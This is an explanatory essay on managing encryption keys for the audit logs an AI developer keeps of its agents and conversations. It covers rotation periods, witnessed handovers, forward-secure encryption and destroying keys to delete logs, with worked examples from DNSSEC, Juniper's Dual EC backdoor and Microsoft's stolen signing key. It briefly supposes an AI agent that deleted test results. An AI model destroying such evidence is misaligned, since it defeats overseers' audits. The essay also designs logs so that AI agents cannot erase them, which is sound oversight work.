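Barker and Barker's text is a draft of the next edition of NIST's main guide to key management, last finalized in May 2020. For key pairs that protect communications, the draft suggests using the public key for no more than one or two years, mainly because an intruder is more likely to reach a key over a longer period. For pairs that protect stored data, such as these logs, it gives no specific period. The limit on the public key should depend on how many entry keys it encrypts, and the private key has to be kept until nobody needs those entry keys.

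If a developer changes keys every quarter and keeps each log entry for five years, the holder needs 20 private keys to cover the whole log, or 21 for most of each quarter, because some entries from the oldest quarter have not yet expired. The table compares quarterly changes with other intervals for a service that logs a billion tokens a day. The last column assumes that each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen.

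| Key period | Private keys for five years | Share of the log one key opens | Tokens one key exposes | Chance that a thief gets at least one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 1.7% | 30 billion | 45% |
| One quarter | 20 | 5% | 91 billion | 18% |
| One year | 5 | 20% | 365 billion | 5% |
| Five years | 1 | 100% | 1.8 trillion | 1% |

The expected loss is 1% of the log in every row. Shorter periods replace a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a little. That helps a developer worried about distillation, because a rival needs a lot of text to train on. A user with a single conversation in the log gains nothing, because the risk to that conversation is 1% whichever period the developer chooses.

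The risks to the keys are also unlikely to be independent. If all twenty are in one safe, a burglar can take them all, and changing keys quarterly will have achieved little. The holder needs only the newest key for routine tests, so it can keep the others offline and in more than one place. The table also leaves out unnoticed thefts. A thief who copies the current key in February can't read entries written after March if the key changes quarterly, but can read everything written until the end of December if it changes yearly.

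*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that encrypts each request and response under an application-wide public key and divides the private key into shares. When someone disputes a result, each member of a committee rebuilds the private key inside protected hardware, decrypts the entry and runs the model again. One compromised machine could therefore leak the key to every entry encrypted under it, including those nobody disputed. Replacing the key every week would limit the leak to a week of entries. Disputes in EigenAI must begin within a fixed window, so its operators could destroy each old key soon after the window closes. Auditors have no such deadline and may need old keys for longer.

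Quarterly keys seem a reasonable choice for most logs. Monthly keys would triple the number of handovers, and Barker and Barker warn that frequent changes can increase the risk of exposure when people make them by hand. A very busy service could also set a maximum number of entries per key and change keys early once it is reached.

### The internet's root key

The best public example of a planned key change comes from DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets computers check whether the answers they get when looking up internet names are genuine. The checks lead back to a single root key, which IANA, run by ICANN, uses at ceremonies attended by outside representatives of the internet community. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists every ceremony since the early years, along with the keys generated or deleted and the hardware destroyed at each. There are usually four ceremonies a year,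 and each normally approves the working keys for one quarter. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the participants approved keys for three quarters at once in case they could not meet again.

ICANN has changed the root key only twice. It planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because data suggested that too many systems did not yet have the new key. For the second change, which took longer to prepare, ICANN generated a key in 2023, then abandoned it and made another in April 2024 because, it said, new hardware required a new key. It published that key in January 2025, 21 months before using it, to give computers time to add it to their trusted keys.

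The new key took over on October 11, 2026, as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, records that ICANN announced the switch four days later and was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German newsletter, describes two of the problems. One administrator reported failed lookups and stuck email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key.

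IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for January 11, 2027. Computers can still trust the key until then. It leaves the public list on March 22. IANA plans to delete the private half at a ceremony on April 29 and to generate the next root key the following day.

A developer can use the same witnesses, advance publication and fixed dates for its log, but on a different timescale. Two or three weeks' notice of a new log key is enough, because it has to reach only a few logging servers, whereas a new root key has to reach millions of computers. The old log key has to be kept much longer than the old root key. The root key only makes signatures, so IANA can delete the retired one six months after its last use. A log key retired on the same day would still be needed to open entries in October 2031.

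### Handing over a log key

Suppose a new log key takes over on July 1, 2027. In early June, the key holder generates the key pair on a device with no network connection, in front of witnesses from the developer, the auditor and a body that represents users. The witnesses check the device's serial number and the hash of its software against a script that everyone received beforehand. They can't see the private key. They write down the hash of the public key and sign a statement that the device produced that key. The holder then backs up the private key on a second device and stores that device in another building.

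The holder publishes the public key (1,568 bytes for ML-KEM-1024) with the signed statement. The developer's staff compute the key's hash themselves and compare it with the one on the statement before installing the key. They also add the hash to the log's chain of links, which fixes the date.

The next step is to test the key. Barker and Barker require anyone who receives a public key to check, before using it, that the other side has the matching private key. The logging server encrypts a random number as a test entry, and the holder has to decrypt it and send the number back. The test should run on the server that will write the real log, because a test on a different machine would not reveal that an engineer had installed the wrong file. Without a test, the mistake could go unnoticed for years, since the server can encrypt to a wrong key as easily as to the right one.

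On July 1 the server starts using the new key at an agreed entry number, and it records which key protects each entry. If something goes wrong, the server should go back to the old public key for a few days rather than store readable text, which would break the promise to users, or stop the log, which would leave a gap just when an auditor might suspect one. Once the switch has worked, the developer removes the old public key from every server, and the holder moves the old private key into offline storage. The holder's inventory lists the private key's location and the earliest date the holder may destroy it, June 30, 2032.

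### Juniper's replaced constant

A secret change to Juniper's firewalls shows why everyone has to check the public key so carefully. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American network equipment maker, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which organisations used to encrypt traffic between offices. Part of the change affected Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST had standardised in 2006. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that someone who knew a secret relation between them could predict its output.

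Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary powers modulo 97 show the idea. Let P = 28 and Q = 5. If the generator's secret state is 7, it outputs Q⁷ = 40 and moves to a new state, P⁷ = 77. An eavesdropper sees only the 40. But whoever chose the constants knows a trapdoor, the exponent 3 in 5³ = 28, so they can cube the output, 40³ = 77, to get the new state and all later output.

Now suppose an intruder replaces the 5 with 42. The generator outputs 42⁷ = 19 and moves to the same new state, 77. Cubing 19 gives 69 instead of 77, so the old trapdoor no longer works. The intruder chose 42 because 42⁵ = 28, which means that raising the output to the fifth power gives the new state (19⁵ = 77). The firewall works as before, but the intruder can now predict its random numbers and the holder of the old trapdoor can't.

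In 2012 someone made this kind of change in Juniper's software. The firewalls used the generator to make encryption keys and also sent some of its raw output over the network, so whoever held the new trapdoor could decrypt recorded traffic. Juniper took about three years to find the change. Its first fix restored the constant it had used earlier, but outsiders could not check how Juniper had chosen that one either.

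The public key on a logging server is a constant of the same kind. In the Blum–Goldwasser example, an intruder could replace N = 253 with 209, which is 11 × 19. The server would keep writing entries that looked normal, but the intruder, not the key holder, could read them. A test entry would expose the substitution unless the intruder used the real key for anything that looked like a test, which is another reason for the holder to test a few ordinary entries each day.

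### A key that stayed valid too long

Microsoft created a signing key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but did not. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used the stolen key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had stopped changing keys of this type in 2021, after a manual change contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic warning for keys that had become too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business accounts. Microsoft has not established how the hackers got the key.

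The key holder and the developer both need retirement-date alarms that reach people outside the team responsible, because that team has the strongest reason to put off a risky change. Regular practice also makes the change less risky, since staff who replace a key every quarter are less likely to cause an outage than staff who try it once in five years.

But retiring a key on time would have protected Microsoft far better than it can protect a log. If Microsoft's systems had rejected the key after March 2021, the forged tokens would have failed in 2023. No system can reject a decryption key in that way, so a thief who has the encrypted files and steals a log key two years after its retirement can still read every entry from the period when the key was in use.

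### When a key holder leaves

An auditor's contract may end while the old logs must stay readable for years. One of the best reasons to make the auditor and the key holder separate organisations is that the developer can then replace the auditor without changing any keys.

A departing auditor that holds the private keys could pass them to its successor. This is quick, but no one can prove that the auditor has not kept a copy. The auditor could instead stay on only as custodian of the old keys, under a separate contract that pays for their storage until the last log entry expires. That avoids copying the keys, but it depends on an organisation that no longer has much interest in the work.

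A cleaner method is to replace the encrypted entry keys. The departing holder decrypts each key and encrypts it again under the successor's public key. The logs, including gigabytes of activations, stay as they are. One processor core can do both steps for a key in well under a millisecond, so ten million entries would take less than three hours. If several holders share the key, each departing holder does this for its own shares.

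After checking a sample of the new entry keys, the developer deletes the old ones. An old private key is then useful only to someone who has a copy of the deleted entry keys. The departing auditor may well have a copy, since it needed its own set of the files to prevent the developer from withholding them. The successor should therefore assume that its predecessor can still read the old logs, and the contract should impose penalties for reading them.

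Replacing the encrypted entry keys also changes stored data that the developer has already committed to. To avoid breaking the chain, the server should compute each link from the encrypted text and a hash of the entry key, leaving out the encrypted entry key, which a later holder may need to replace.

### Forward-secure encryption

Forward-secure public-key encryption lets the private key change while the public key stays the same. Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Jonathan Katz published the first such scheme in 2003. The sender encrypts using the public key and the number of the current period. At the end of each period, the key holder computes the next private key from the current one, then erases the old key. The calculation can't be reversed, so a thief who steals the current key can't read messages from earlier periods.

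A hash chain like the ones that protect ordinary logs would not be enough, because the developer would need the secret in order to encrypt. Canetti, Halevi and Katz arranged the secrets in a tree instead. For a year of four quarters, a starting secret produces one secret for each half of the year, and each of these produces two quarterly secrets. The holder works as follows:

- In the first quarter, it keeps the secrets for the first quarter, the second quarter and the second half of the year, and erases everything above them.
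- When the second quarter starts, it erases the secret for the first.
- When the third quarter starts, it erases the secret for the second, uses the half-year secret to compute those for the third and fourth, and erases the half-year secret too.

Someone who steals the holder's secrets in the third quarter can read entries from July to December but not those from January to June. Even with daily periods for twenty years, the holder would need to keep at most 14 secrets at a time.

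Early versions relied on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break. *A Post-Quantum Secure Lattice-Based Forward-Secure Identity Based Encryption* (2026) describes a version based on lattices. Its setup fixes the total number of time periods, and each update securely deletes the previous private key.

This protection suits messages that people read once, but it conflicts with the purpose of an audit log. A holder who erased the March key in April could not help with the June inquiry into the agent that deleted test results in March. The holder could wait five years before erasing each key, but it would then have to keep the secret for the oldest retained period, which also produces all the later secrets. A thief with that secret could read five years of old entries and every new one until the developer changed the public key. With separate quarterly keys, the same thief might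 get only one quarter's entries.

Forward-secure encryption is practical mainly because nobody has to distribute new public keys. That matters when millions of people send messages to one recipient, but a log has only one sender. Separate keys are simpler and safer for logs.

Signatures don't have this conflict. Forward-secure signatures, which *FROG* (2022) describes, protect old records from forgery much as forward-integrity logs do, and anyone can still check the old signatures after the signer erases the private keys that made them. A developer that signs its log links should use forward-secure signatures.

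### Deleting logs by destroying keys

A developer that wants to delete old logs has to find every copy, including those on backup tapes and in other companies' data centres. The key holder can make all the copies unreadable by destroying one private key, even copies that the developer has forgotten or a thief has taken. This fails if someone has kept the entry keys or later breaks the cipher, so the developer should still delete the files it can find.

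The holder has to destroy every copy of the key, including any backup in another building. Barker and Barker note that an ordinary delete command may not remove a key completely, and that keys held in a computer's memory for a long time can leave traces there. Destroying the whole device in front of witnesses is more convincing than deleting the key, and IANA does this with its old hardware.

Destroying a quarterly private key deletes the whole quarter's log. If a user asks to have one conversation deleted, the developer can erase that conversation's encrypted entry key and leave the rest of the log readable. The chain of links stays intact, so an auditor can see that an entry existed and that someone removed it. But any other copy of the encrypted entry key would still work until the holder destroyed the quarterly private key.

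The same convenience makes it easy to destroy evidence. Someone who wanted to hide an incident could make three months of records permanently unreadable by erasing a 64-byte seed and its backups, without having to find the developer's files, and then describe it as routine deletion. In a two-of-three group, two holders acting together could do this, or one could do it through carelessness after another had lost its key.

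A holder should therefore announce each planned destruction publicly, perhaps sixty days ahead, so that auditors, courts and affected users can object. If someone needs particular entries for a dispute, the holder can encrypt the keys to those entries again under a separate key and destroy the rest on schedule. Neither the developer nor its AI agents should have a vote on the date or any technical means of triggering the destruction. A court that orders a developer to preserve its logs will also have to notify the key holder, who could otherwise make them unreadable by destroying the keys on schedule.

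If there is a serious dispute about whether to destroy a key, it is better to wait, because the holder can destroy the key later but can't recover it once it's gone. Each extension should be limited to named entries and have an end date. Otherwise, disputes could become an excuse to keep everything, and the developer's promise to delete users' conversations would mean very little.

### After a theft or a broken cipher

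When a key holder suspects that a key has been stolen, the developer should stop encrypting under it the same day. This requires a ready replacement, so the holder should always have one spare key pair that has already passed the handover test. ICANN plans to publish future root keys about two years before it needs them, partly so that it can switch keys early in an emergency.

The holder then works out what the thief could have read. The label on each entry shows which key protects it, and records of access to the key may show when the theft could have happened. Barker and Barker allow people to keep using a stolen key to decrypt existing data if they know the risk. An auditor can therefore finish an inquiry with the old key, and the published links still make changes to earlier entries detectable.

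A broken cipher is worse, because it can affect every key period at once. The discoveries of late 2026 make this worth planning for, even though the standard version of ML-KEM remains secure. Separate keys may still slow an attacker. If a quantum computer took a week to break each key, reading a whole log encrypted with twenty quarterly keys would take twenty weeks.

After either event, the developer can protect the stored log by adding a second layer of encryption. It encrypts each encrypted entry key again under a new public key that uses a sound scheme, then erases the single-layer version. With a new ML-KEM-1024 key, this increases the overhead from about 1,600 to about 3,200 bytes per entry. The developer can do this without the holder's help, and nobody has to decrypt an entry key. Removing the outer layer returns exactly the original data, so it still matches the published links.

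The auditor then needs both the old and new private keys to open an entry, so the holder must not destroy the old key hastily. If the symmetric cipher itself failed, the developer would have to add a layer of encryption to all the text and activations, which would take much longer. No one has found a practical attack on AES that would make this necessary.

Re-encrypting the logs does not protect earlier copies, including any the developer has kept, because those have only the old layer of encryption. Barker and Barker advise treating encrypted data as suspect if outsiders could have obtained it before the cipher or key failed, even if its owner has since re-encrypted it.

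The people affected can still limit the harm. Agents' logs often contain passwords and access keys for other systems, and the developer should replace any that might appear in exposed entries. It should also tell users which months of conversations are at risk. The developer could have reduced the exposure itself only when it wrote the entries, by logging less or by combining two encryption schemes from the start.
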